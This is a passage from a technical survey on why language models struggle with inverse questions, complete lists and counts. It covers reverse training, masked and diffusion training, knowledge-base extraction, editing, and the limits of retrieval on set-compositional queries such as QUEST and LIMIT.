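The full list gives almost no hint about the answer, so the first gain is the better estimate of how much the format alone had hidden. It makes up about two-thirds of the smaller model's total gain but only about a quarter of the larger model's. Most of the larger model's gain came after the program had narrowed the choices. That help came from outside the model, because the database supplied the candidates.

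Constrained decoding partly remedies incomplete lists. Restricting the larger model to names of the right kind raised its completeness from 31.9% to 42.6%, but it still left out more than half of the correct answers. On a subset of the questions, printing the candidates in Llama 3.1 8B's prompt instead gave higher completeness than constrained decoding (39.6% against 33.3%), but lower precision (27.5% against 32.8%) and about the same F1.

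### The odds of a complete list

High accuracy on single members does not add up to reliable lists. Suppose a set has 20 members, and a model recalls each one independently with probability 0.95. The probability that the list is complete is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The list lacks exactly one member 38% of the time and two or more members 26% of the time. Average completeness is still 95%, and a list with one name missing and none wrong has an F1 of 0.97. If someone counted the names to answer "How many?", however, the total would be wrong in almost two cases out of three. Longer lists fare much worse:

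| Members | Average number missing | Chance of a complete list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 77% |
| 20 | 1 | 36% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 229 (the physics Nobel data) | 11 | about 1 in 126,000 |

To produce all 20 members nine times out of ten, the model would have to recall each one with a probability of about 0.995.

The result depends heavily on the unrealistic assumption that the model recalls each member independently. Suppose a model has memorized a page listing all 20 members, and it reproduces the page 95% of the time and otherwise returns nothing. It then names each member 95% of the time and gives the complete list equally often. A model that always names the same 19 members and never the twentieth also averages 95%, but it never gives the complete list. An accuracy of 95% on single members is therefore compatible with any rate of complete lists from 0 to 95%.

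Real lists probably combine both patterns. Yan and Jia found that earlier answers help models recall later ones, which links the members. Members also differ in fame, and Calderon and colleagues found that models have much more trouble recalling obscure facts.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about the least prominent answers. It contains 1,094 questions to which reliable sources give conflicting answers, nearly always two. For example, IMDb gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and another website gives August 27. The researchers asked 32 models to answer from memory. The best, the open model Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one to 45.3%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave both about half the time.

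Unlike items in an ordinary list, these answers conflict, so giving only August 26 may be reasonable. The study is still useful here because it shows when models tended to leave an answer out. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a public collection of web text supported each answer. Models gave both answers more often when more documents supported the rarer one. When that number was one standard deviation higher, the share of complete replies was 15 percentage points higher. The collection only approximates what any particular model read, so this is a correlation.

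The models also tended to miss the same answers. On 206 of the questions, none of the 32 models gave every answer. If the models had missed answers independently, there would almost certainly have been no such questions. The same problem can affect repeated attempts by one model. If each of a list's 20 members had an independent 95% chance of appearing, pooling a few replies would soon produce all 20. But if the model names the same 19 every time, its replies will agree and more attempts won't add the twentieth. Methods for estimating what a list omits have to allow for these repeated omissions.

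### Counting without a list

A model can answer "How many people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics?" by recalling a total stated in its training text, which is a forward query with a number as its answer. It can also recall the winners and count them. The two results may differ because they come from different training sentences. The stated total may be out of date, and omissions or errors in the recalled list can make the count wrong.

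No published study seems to have run the obvious experiment of asking a model for a total, asking it separately for the members, and comparing the two. Direct evidence on closed-book counting is thin in general. LM-KBC 2023 included two relations that asked for a number, how many children a person has and how many episodes a television series has. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey, concluded that models needed more work before they could reliably supply facts to a database. It described matching counts to lists as an open problem, partly because good reference data is hard to make.

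The closest recent evidence is the second part of Zhang and colleagues' study. They wrote 4,800 multiple-choice questions that require a model to filter, count or compare the members of a set without showing it the set. The open models scored between 16% and 44%, where guessing would score 10 to 12.5%. How well a model listed a set had almost no relationship to how well it answered questions about it (a rank correlation of 0.002). The researchers then gave the models various kinds of help:

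| Help given | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| The model first lists the members it considers relevant | 33.3% |
| The prompt contains the correct full list | 33.9% |
| The model reasons step by step | 34.1% |
| The model lists members and reasons step by step | 34.4% |
| The prompt contains the correct list and the model reasons | 46.8% |

Neither the correct list nor writing out the working helped the models much on its own. The small benefit from the list alone fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models can barely compare or subtract remembered attributes without writing them down. Even with both kinds of help, the models got more than half of the questions wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger commercial model, scored 65.2% with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers examined 100 of its errors and attributed 42 to missing facts and 38 to mistakes in the operations. Most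 questions combined several operations, so none of these figures measures counting alone.

Language models can miscount even when the items are in the prompt. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested models on lists of 3 to 15 words. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model, had accuracies of only 5%, 25% and 0% at some odd lengths. It tended to answer 12 when given 11 common words, and 14 when given 15. But a simple linear formula applied to the network's internal state near its end gave the right count at least 85% of the time at every length except 12, where it was right 75% of the time. The network contained the information, but the model did not use it in its reply. Other models made different errors. A model that numbers the items as it writes them avoids most of the difficulty, but its count will still miss any items it leaves out.

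### Copying a model's memory into a table

If a model can't reliably answer a question about a set, one option is to extract its facts first and query them afterwards. In the GPTKB project, a program asks the model for facts about one entity, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. It then asks for facts about each named entity among the objects, and repeats the process. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that the first run, which used GPT-4o mini and started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush, produced 101 million facts about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours, for $3,500.

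The result is an ordinary database that a program can scan, search in either direction and count. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1 for $14,000 and published 100 million facts that users can query in SPARQL, a language for such databases. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) lets users choose a topic and a model, then build and download a database of their own. Other systems don't build a database and instead run database queries directly against a model's memory.

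The table gives exact answers to inverse and aggregate queries, but only for what it contains. The first run used 567,000 different names for relations. If the table uses "employer" for one person and "works at" for another, a query for "employer" misses the second person. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a version that merges duplicate names during the extraction and keeps a record of each decision for users to inspect. This version has 38.4 million facts, 1.6 million entities and 207,600 relations.

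Merging names does not help with entities that the program never reaches. The first run stopped at ten steps from Vannevar Bush because the researchers set that limit, and an entity can enter the table only if the model mentions it when asked about something else. Suppose the program starts with Ada Lindqvist. The model names Bergen and Halden Optics, and when asked about Halden Optics, it lists Ada and Bruno as staff. Bruno leads to Lyon, but when asked about Lyon, the model describes the city's rivers and cathedral and doesn't mention Dario. The program therefore never queries the model about Dario, although the model would have given his employer correctly, and a count of Halden Optics staff returns 2 instead of 4.

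## Changes to training data, objectives and architecture

Researchers have tried to make models answer inverse questions directly by changing the training text, the prediction task or the model's architecture. Copying a model's facts into a table doesn't change the model, and the table can hold only what the model already produces.

### Training on reversed text

A model that trains on "Ada Lindqvist was born in Bergen" never has to predict Ada from Bergen. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, supplied the missing practice by giving the model every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The model still works from left to right, so the backwards text is in effect a second language that it learns alongside English. The researchers compared several ways of turning a text around:

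| Method | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| No change | Ada Lindqvist was born in Bergen |
| Reverse every word | Bergen in born was Lindqvist Ada |
| Reverse, but keep names whole | Bergen in born was Ada Lindqvist |
| Reverse random chunks | in Bergen / was born / Ada Lindqvist |

In the last method, a program cuts the text into chunks of random length, reverses their order and puts a marker between them. It cuts the text differently each time the text comes up.

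When training text is reversed, names have to stay whole because ordinary answers use them in their normal word order. In a small test with invented code names, the training text stated every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse. Ordinary training scored 0% on the missing reversals. Reversing the text word by word scored 95.8% with two-word names but 2.0% with five-word names, while keeping names whole scored 100% at both lengths. Reversing the order of random chunks also scored 100%, provided the longest allowed chunk could hold a whole name.

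Golovneva and colleagues then repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with 100,000 synthetic biographies. The table shows the percentage of people whose full name the model produced from the clues in the question.

| Clues | Ordinary training | Names kept whole | Random chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six attributes | 0.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Four attributes | 0.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Three attributes | 0.0 | 87.8 | 80.7 |
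| Birth date only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row matters most to users, who usually ask about one attribute at a time. Shared birthdays explain only part of the failure, since a perfect model that named one person for each date would still be right about half the time. Golovneva and colleagues attribute the zeros to the position of the name, which comes after all six attributes in a reversed biography, so the model learns to produce the name from the combination and can't produce it from a single attribute.

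Most of the evidence comes from small synthetic datasets, but the same researchers also pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on ordinary text. One model was trained on 2 trillion tokens in the usual order. Others were trained on half of that text in both directions, which took the same amount of computing. When asked for the celebrity child of a given parent, the best of these gave the right name at least once in ten tries for 10.4% of the questions, against 3.9% for the ordinary model. It averaged 47.6% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model and 47.5% for a model trained on the same trillion tokens only forwards. Reverse training therefore lowered the benchmark average by almost two points when the amount of computing was held equal, but did not lower it when the amount of text was held equal. Finding names in trillions of tokens also takes a lot of computing,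 so the researchers kept names whole in only 5% of the reversed text.

Reverse training also works when a model learns new facts by fine-tuning. When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on text about invented celebrities that put the name first, reversing the order of random chunks raised its score on inverse questions from 0% to 99%. When the text put the description first, reversal that kept names whole raised the score only from 4% to 6%, because it still scrambled the description that the model had to produce. Reversing the order of random chunks of up to 25 tokens raised it to 70%.

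### Sentences that state nothing new

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called the "Identity Bridge", which consists of sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice". It needs no reversed sentences, and the sentences it uses contain no information about who is married to whom or who was born where.

A simplified example with one person, one city and no relation shows how they can still help. The forward fact requires a weight of 1 from Ada to Bergen, and x is the weight an inverse question would need.

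| Score for | Input: Ada | Input: Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | x |
| Bergen | 1 | 0 |

Gradient descent favors tables with a small nuclear norm. For this table the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is zero, so the model doesn't learn the inverse fact. The identity sentences turn both zeros into ones. For x between 0 and 1, the norm is then

√(4 + (1 − x)²)

This is about 2.24 when x is 0 and exactly 2 when x is 1, so the smallest table now contains the inverse fact. Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a one-layer network with two or more pairs, under the same strong assumptions as their proof that forward facts alone are not enough.

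The plain version failed in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 randomly matched couples, and it never learned to reverse them. Asked for Bob's wife, it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time, because the identity sentences had taught it to copy the name. The version that worked used three kinds of training question, whose answers amounted to these statements:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
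- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" go with the same name, and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. It can then infer that Bob's wife is Alice. Accuracy on inverse questions rose from zero to about 50% for both marriages and parent-child relations.

Small changes to the setup had large effects on accuracy. It was close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long. It also varied between 12% and 55% depending on the strength of weight decay. The model slowly returned to copying during training, which Ma and colleagues identify as the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

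The Identity Bridge may save little work in practice. To write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", a program needs a rule that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", and with that rule it could write "Bob's wife is Alice" instead. The method also depends on each question having one answer. "The person born in Bruno's birthplace is Bruno" would be false in the table of six people, because Dario was born in Lyon too. The result matters more for theory, since it shows that a left-to-right model can learn to reverse a fact without training on the two names in the opposite order.

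### Hiding words instead of predicting the next one

Developers can change which words the model has to predict instead of rewriting the text. For example, if they hide "Ada" in "Ada was born in Bergen" and train the model to restore it, the model has to predict the person from the city.

In 2023, Lv and colleagues tested how the training task affects inverse questions using GLM, a family of models that can train on either next-token prediction or blank-filling. They fine-tuned the same models on the same facts about invented celebrities and changed only the prediction task. With next-token training, the models scored 0% on inverse questions. With blank-filling, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 88% and the 10-billion-parameter model 74%, but the larger model's score on forward questions fell from 72% to 63%.

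Llama normally can't attend to later tokens, so Lv and colleagues altered its attention during fine-tuning to allow this. Llama had not been trained to use tokens ahead of its current position, so the altered calculation treats a token three places ahead, for example, as if it were three places behind. After fine-tuning, the model generates text from left to right as usual. The method raised Llama's score on the inverse questions by about 70 points.

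A newer method doesn't alter the network at all. Each training example contains a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence. If the first copy reads "(blank) was born in Bergen", the model can use Bergen to predict "Ada" at the start of the second. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared this method with the older hidden-word training of BERT, a model that sees the whole sentence at once. They used four benchmarks, and ordinary next-token training scored near 0% on all of them. These are the inverse scores on three:

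| Benchmark | BERT-style training | Hidden copy, then full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 abstract entities with 20 relations | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Both methods also beat next-token training on the fourth, a hierarchy of invented categories. The two columns don't isolate the effect of the method, because the last two rows compare a BERT-style model with 340 million parameters to Gemma 3 with 4 billion, and their original training differed. The scores also don't show that the models learned to reverse facts without reversed examples, since the training text stated most facts in both directions and left out the reversals of only some.

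Both methods fail completely if training never hides the first entity. On the benchmark with abstract entities, Coda-Forno and colleagues varied which parts of a sentence training could hide. Hiding the first entity some of the time was nearly enough for the method that uses a hidden copy, but BERT-style training succeeded reliably only when it sometimes hid the first entity and sometimes the second. Hiding words at random meets both conditions, but fine-tuning a model on questions with only the answers hidden may not.

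Both methods seem to store the two directions as separate entries, but they arrange the entries differently. After BERT-style training, the link between a fact and its reversal resembled the link between two facts about the same person, whereas with the other method it resembled the link between unrelated facts.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model extends hidden-word training to writing whole texts. During training, it restores words hidden at random, sometimes when nearly all the words in a text are hidden. To answer a question, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. The best-known open examples are LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion.

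Hiding "Ada" in "Ada was born in Bergen" trains the model to produce "Ada" when "Bergen" comes after it. In an inverse question such as "Bergen is the birthplace of", "Bergen" comes before the answer. Jeon and colleagues point out that training on one order doesn't automatically help with the other, and they analyze a one-layer network to find out why it helps in practice.

In that network, each visible token adds something to the score of every candidate for the blank. Bergen's contribution to the score for Ada is

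α × Y(Ada, Bergen)

Here α is the attention from the blank to Bergen, and Y(Ada, Bergen) is a stored weight. In most current designs, a token's position affects only the attention, so both arrangements use the same stored weight. A training step on the hidden "Ada" raises Y(Ada, Bergen) and lowers Bergen's weights for all other candidates. The stronger weight can then help answer the inverse question, as long as the attention from the blank to Bergen is high enough when Bergen comes first. Jeon and colleagues prove that attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together, under statistical assumptions that real models may not meet.

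They also show that practice in one direction improves the other. Write p for the list of probabilities that the model gives to all candidates, and e for a list with 1 for Ada and 0 for everyone else. The inner product of the two gradients for Bergen's stored weights is

α(forward) × α(inverse) × (p(forward) − e) · (p(inverse) − e)

Each difference is negative for Ada and positive for every other candidate. Multiplying them entry by entry gives only positive numbers, so their sum is positive. A small step that reduces the forward error therefore also reduces the inverse error.

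The way a model encodes position affects its accuracy on inverse questions, as this account predicts. Jeon and colleagues tested a one-layer diffusion network that had seen pairs in only one order. It scored 11.5% on inverse questions with an older scheme that mixes position into the stored content, 43.1% with the scheme most current models use, and 99.8% with one that adds only a simple distance penalty to attention. A left-to-right network scored 0%.

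Large diffusion models also do better than left-to-right ones. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned several models on facts stated in one direction and tested them in both directions. Each cell gives accuracy in the trained direction, then in the inverse.

| Facts | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Qwen 3.5 4B (left to right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 76.7% / 48.3% | 62.0% / 50.0% | 99.0% / 3.0% |
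| Child, then parent | 87.7% / 43.7% | 83.0% / 54.0% | 100.0% / 1.0% |
| T-REx (entities and descriptions) | 92.3% / 81.5% | 83.0% / 35.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

*DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for families but interprets it as evidence that diffusion models still suffer from the reversal curse. LLaDA scored 92.0% in the trained direction and 46.7% when asked "Who is B's child?". It scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which keeps the names in the trained order but changes the wording. Inverse accuracy was below 1% on companies and their chief executives.

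The training procedure may explain the worst of these results. He and colleagues gave LLaDA three passes over the statements with random words hidden, then 50 passes over questions with only the answer hidden. The second stage trained the model to produce the executive from the company, never the reverse, so it did not meet the condition that Coda-Forno and colleagues identified. He and colleagues blame an imbalance in the data, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

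The DiffER remedy hides names as whole units, adds reversed statements for 200 facts, and trains the model to fill in the inverse relation for 200. It raised the family score from 46.7% to 49.8% and the company scores to just under 3%. If the test included the 200 facts with reversed statements, about 13% of the family data, the model could have achieved the family gain by memorizing those statements.

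*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that left-to-right models do better than diffusion models when computing power is limited, but diffusion models overtake them when text is scarce and training has to repeat it. Diffusion models learned almost as much from repeated text as from fresh text for up to 100 passes, compared with about four for left-to-right models. The theory by Jeon and colleagues does not explain how a model learns which relations it may reverse. If Ada is Bruno's manager, a model that reverses too freely may wrongly conclude that Bruno is Ada's manager.

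### One representation for each entity

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that hidden-word training works around the underlying problem, because the model still doesn't store the two directions as one fact. They trained GPT-2-style networks on invented facts, stating both directions for most entities and only one for the rest. When each entity had its own vector instead of a name, the networks learned to reverse the remaining facts with ordinary left-to-right training. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When the entities had two-token names, accuracy was 0%.

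Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why names cause the failure. One is that the network represents an entity differently when it reads the name, in its lower layers, and when it predicts the name, in its upper layers. What it learns about Bergen as an answer then doesn't attach to Bergen as a question. The other reason is that similar names interfere with each other during learning. If a and b are the internal vectors for two people, a training step on both changes a by

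−η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

Here η is the step size, L is the error, and α and β are the activity patterns that the two names produce. The first term is the correction meant for a, and the second is a correction meant for the other person. The second term disappears only if the two patterns don't overlap, and the patterns for people who share a first name are likely to overlap.

To address the inconsistency, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the vector for the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. The model is trained to pick that vector out from those of other entities. It could reverse facts, but it did worse as the networks got deeper or more entities shared a name part. With 20 entities sharing each part, some deep networks scored close to zero.

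A memory layer reduced the interference between names. It is very wide and activates only a few units for each name, so different names share almost no units. The layer improved accuracy much more than ordinary layers with almost the same number of parameters. It didn't help a network that still predicted tokens, so the method needs both the memory layer and the change in what the network predicts.

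The design requires knowing where each entity's name appears in a sentence. The memory layer also treats every name as a separate entity, so it would represent Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens as two people. Wang and Sun tested the design only on one-to-one relations, and they did so by ranking a fixed set of entities against the predicted vector, which is easier than generating a name. They describe the problem as far from solved.

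### Correcting a fact in both directions

Editing can test whether a model links the two directions of a fact. An editing method changes a few of the model's parameters to replace one fact without retraining the whole model. If the model stores the two directions separately, an edit that changes Ada's birthplace from Bergen to Turin may leave it still naming Ada when asked who was born in Bergen.

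Kim and colleagues ran this test on their networks trained on invented families. They picked one network that could infer reversed facts and one that couldn't, and made 50 separate edits to each, each replacing a woman's husband. Both networks nearly always gave the new husband afterwards. In the network that could infer reversed facts, the edit also changed its answers about the new husband's wife and children, and about the children's father. In the other network, it almost never did.

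The edits spread best in networks where a matrix for each relation described the internal states well. The quality of this fit explained about 94% of the variation across networks in how far edits spread (R² = 0.939). The correlation doesn't prove that the matrices cause the edits to spread, since successful training could produce both. The networks had 206 million parameters, and Kim and colleagues don't know whether large pretrained models contain similar structures.

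Diffusion models allow a different approach, which Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) developed in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* after tracing where these models look up facts. In the first layer, attention mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever entity is visible. The model therefore looks up "Ada was born in" and "Bergen is the birthplace of" under different internal keys, and an edit that works for one key may not work for the other.

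Multi-View Edit makes many versions of a single sentence linking a person to a new city. Some versions hide the city, the person or part of the relation, and others add text before or after the sentence. The method finds one adjustment that works across all the forward versions and another for the inverse versions, and writes both into the early layers. On a benchmark of inverse questions, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Published editing methods for left-to-right models gained less than three points. At least 97.6% of the edits still worked on the original wording.

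Guo and colleagues install each direction of a fact separately, so their result fits the view that models store the two directions as separate entries. Their method also trains the model toward a single name in the inverse direction. In the table of six people, moving Ada's birthplace to Turin would make her one of three people born there, along with Chiara and Farid. The inverse scores don't show whether an edited model could still name the other two.

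### Lists, counts and larger models

None of these studies scored a list for completeness or asked a model to count the members of a set. Some used scoring that hides missing answers. Jeon and colleagues accepted either parent when both were correct, and Golovneva and colleagues counted a question as answered if any attempt named the right celebrity.

Reversing the training text would probably help less with lists than with single answers. Take four reversed sentences of the form "Halden Optics at works Ada Lindqvist", one for each employee. They train the model to follow the company with each of the four names about a quarter of the time, which is enough to name one employee. No sentence puts Bruno after Ada or shows where the list ends. A user could ask repeatedly and collect the names, but even if every reply were correct and each name equally likely, seeing all four would take

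4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 8.3

replies on average. For 229 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, the same formula gives about 1,377. The user would also have no way to tell that the collection was complete.

Diffusion training has a similar limit. In the one-layer analysis, a training step that hides "Bruno" in "Bruno was born in Lyon" raises Lyon's weight for Bruno and lowers it for every other name, including Dario. A step on Dario's sentence raises the weight for Dario and lowers it for Bruno. Both names fit the same blank, and this ambiguity, which Zucchet and colleagues analyzed, uses up capacity as it does in a left-to-right model.

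The matrices that Kim and colleagues found come closer to handling questions whose answer is a set, because a program could use them to score every pair of people and keep all the pairs above a threshold. But the researchers do this calculation outside the model, on a list of people they supply, and each question about the families they study has only one answer.

The closest test to an aggregate query is an arithmetic task by Wang and Sun. Their network learned facts such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", and had to work out values three steps away from the known ones. This requires reversal, because after adding 5 and 3 the network has to attach the result to Z. With 400 to 6,500 facts per problem, it beat o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two strong models of early 2025, which had the facts in their prompts. However, each equation contains the two numbers to add, while counting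 the staff of Halden Optics would also require finding everyone who belongs in the total.

Nobody has shown that these methods work at the scale of the strongest commercial models. The networks that learned to reverse facts in these studies had at most about 13 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion in the largest Llama 3.1. Only Golovneva and colleagues tested their remedy in general pretraining, on 1 trillion tokens, and most of the other studies taught models a few hundred or a few thousand facts. Large models already answer many inverse questions about well-known facts, so the gain would have to come mainly from questions about obscure facts, which these experiments didn't test at scale.

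The most direct change for lists would be to add complete lists to the training text, such as a sentence naming all four employees of Halden Optics and stating that there are four. These sentences would go out of date whenever someone joined or left. A developer who could write them for every company would already have a database that answers the questions exactly.

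## Document search and its limits on complete answers

A language model can also answer from documents that a search program finds for each question, which requires no change to its parameters. Systems that do this usually work in five steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of up to a few thousand numbers, and the program stores the vectors in an index.
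2. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector of the same length.
3. The program scores each passage by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The encoder's training aims to make this score high for passages that help to answer the question.
4. The program copies the k highest-scoring passages, perhaps 20, into the prompt.
5. The language model reads the passages and writes an answer.

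The whole procedure is called retrieval-augmented answering, and finding passages by comparing vectors is called embedding retrieval. Keyword search replaces the first three steps with an index that lists the passages containing each word. BM25, the standard formula for ranking those passages, gives extra weight to rare words.

### Finding a sentence from either end

Search can remove the direction problem because it can find a sentence from either name in it. In a keyword index, "Lindqvist" and "Bergen" both lead to "Ada Lindqvist was born in Bergen". In a vector index, the sentence's vector also depends on both names. Once the sentence is in the prompt, the model can reverse it, as even small GPT-3 models could in experiments by Berglund and colleagues.

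The sentence that states the fact still has to rank among the top k passages. A question about who was born in Bergen also matches passages about the city's harbor, its rain and its more famous natives, so an obscure person's page may rank too low to be retrieved. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf embedding retrievers have blind spots for particular entities. An inverse question can therefore still fail, though because of the ranking rather than the order of words in the training text.

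### The ceiling on k passages

List questions have a simpler limit. If a question has N correct answers and each passage supports only one of them, a system that gives the model k passages can't exceed k/N completeness. With 20 passages and 100 answers, the maximum is 20%, however good the search and the model are.

| Passages passed on | 4 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers | 229 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
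| 5 | 100% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 9% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 44% |

The ceiling disappears if one passage lists everybody. An encyclopedia's table of physics laureates could supply all 229 names at once, while 229 separate biographies could not fit into 100 passages. Completeness therefore depends on whether somebody has already written the list. (The model could still add a few names from memory, with the omissions and errors that involves.)

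Raising k can add irrelevant passages that the model has to reject. If Halden Optics has four employees with a page each, at least 96 of 100 retrieved passages are irrelevant. The right k depends on the number of answers, which is often what the user wants to find out. The choice of k also limits aggregate queries, since a count over 20 passages with one employee each can't exceed 20.

### Questions that combine conditions

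The ceiling assumes that the search ranks every correct document first. Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023), in *QUEST*, tested how far real systems fall short of that. They combined Wikipedia categories for films, books, plants and animals using "and", "or" and "not", and had crowdworkers rewrite the results as natural questions. The dataset has 3,357 questions, each with at most 20 answers, over 325,505 entities with one document each. The researchers removed the category labels from the documents, so systems had to work from the text.

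Their best system had two stages. An embedding retriever picked 100 documents, then a slower model read each one together with the question and decided whether to keep it. These are its F1 scores by type of question:

| Form | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2004 German novels | 0.27 |
| A or B | Trees of Manitoba or Subarctic America | 0.28 |
| A but not B | Novels set in the 1900s not based on real events | 0.19 |
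| A and B | 1991 novels set in Iceland | 0.09 |
| A and B and C | 2020s drama films shot in Cleveland | 0.09 |
| A and B but not C | Novels set in Vietnam that aren't about war | 0.12 |

A hundred retrieved documents were enough to include every correct one for each question, so the k/N ceiling did not limit the results. But the retriever found only 47.6% of the correct documents on average, and it found all of them for just 14.2% of the questions. The second stage could only discard documents, and it lowered completeness to 36.8%, with a precision of 16.5%.

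Malaviya and colleagues checked a sample of the errors by hand. On "A and B" questions, 83% of the documents that the second stage wrongly kept met one of the two conditions, as though the question had said "or". On "A but not B" questions, 59% of the documents that the retriever wrongly ranked above a correct one belonged to B, the excluded category. The researchers also judged 29% of the sampled false positives to be correct answers missing from Wikipedia's categories, so the true precision was somewhat higher than reported.

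As an early remedy, *SetBERT* (Mai, Gauch and Adams, 2024) fine-tuned encoders on 150,000 generated examples of "and", "or" and "not". Completeness among the top 100 documents on QUEST rose from 18.2% to 29.6% for a small encoder, but only from 30.0% to 31.4% for a larger one.

### Current retrievers on the same questions

In *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026) ran a wide range of retrievers on QUEST and two related datasets. QUEST+VARIANTS adds questions that use the same categories with different logical words. LIMIT+ consists of 50,000 invented people, each with a list of things they like, and 700 questions such as who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams. Because the people are invented, an encoder can't rely on knowledge of them from training.

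The table shows completeness among the top 100 documents as a percentage. SPLADE is a neural model that weights words, including related words that aren't in the text. ModernColBERT stores a separate vector for each token of a document.

| Retriever | Method | QUEST | QUEST+VARIANTS | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | keywords | 19.7 | 9.3 | 83.7 |
| SPLADE | weighted words | 39.3 | 18.6 | 61.4 |
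| GTE-ModernColBERT | many vectors per document | 29.4 | 15.0 | 73.3 |
| GritLM 7B | one vector | 41.9 | 21.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | one vector | 38.4 | 19.6 | 4.5 |
| LogiCol | one vector, trained on logical questions | 41.9 | 21.7 | 1.7 |

The best later score on QUEST is below the 47.6% from 2023, so much larger encoders have not solved the problem. The lower score doesn't mean that retrievers got worse, because the 2023 model was trained on QUEST questions and, of the later models, only LogiCol was.

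Almost every ranking of search methods reverses between QUEST and LIMIT+. On QUEST, a novel's article may mention Reykjavik without using the phrase "set in Iceland", so word matching misses it and a good encoder finds it. On LIMIT+, the question uses the exact word in the document, and single-vector encoders fail. Degenhart and colleagues infer that much of the apparent progress on QUEST comes from matching topics rather than checking conditions. LogiCol's results support this reading, since it ties for first on the kind of question it was trained on and comes last on LIMIT+.

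Search models still handle some logical operators worse than others. Degenhart and colleagues measured this with nDCG, a score that is 1 when all the correct documents come first. On QUEST, GritLM's score fell from about 0.35 on questions with one condition to 0.13 on questions with three. LogiCol scored 0.39 on single conditions, 0.17 on "A but not B" and 0.12 on "A and B". On the "and" questions in LIMIT+, most single-vector models scored close to zero.

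One method handles exclusion by subtracting SPLADE's word weights for the unwanted condition from those for the wanted one. On "A but not B" questions in LIMIT+, this raised the score from 0.17 to 0.37. Adding the weights to find documents that meet every condition worked badly, scoring 0.09 for two conditions and 0.01 for three. Adding weights can give a high score to a document that strongly matches only one condition.

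### What one vector can return

LIMIT+ is an extension of LIMIT, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, built to illustrate a mathematical argument. They start from a relevance matrix, a table with a row for each question and a column for each document, and a 1 wherever the document answers the question. Here is one for three short documents about what people like:

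| Question | Ada's document | Bruno's document | Chiara's document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who likes apples? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who likes chess? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Who likes jazz? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each vector is a single number, with 0.9 for Ada's document, 0.2 for Bruno's and −0.5 for Chiara's. The search scores each document by multiplying its number by the question's. A question with the vector 1 has Ada and Bruno as its top two, and a question with the vector −1 has Chiara and Bruno. Any other nonzero number gives one of these two rankings. No question can return Ada and Chiara together, so the search can't answer the question about jazz. Changing the documents' numbers can change which person is in the middle, but the search still can't return the other two together.

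Two numbers per vector are enough in this case. If the three document vectors point 120 degrees apart, the search returns Ada and Chiara for a question vector that points directly away from Bruno, and it can return the other two pairs in the same way.

Weller and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. It assumes that all vectors have length 1 and that some question must return each possible set of k documents out of n. It also assumes that, for each such question, the lowest-scoring correct document beats the highest-scoring wrong one by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d, meaning the length of each vector, must then satisfy

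d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

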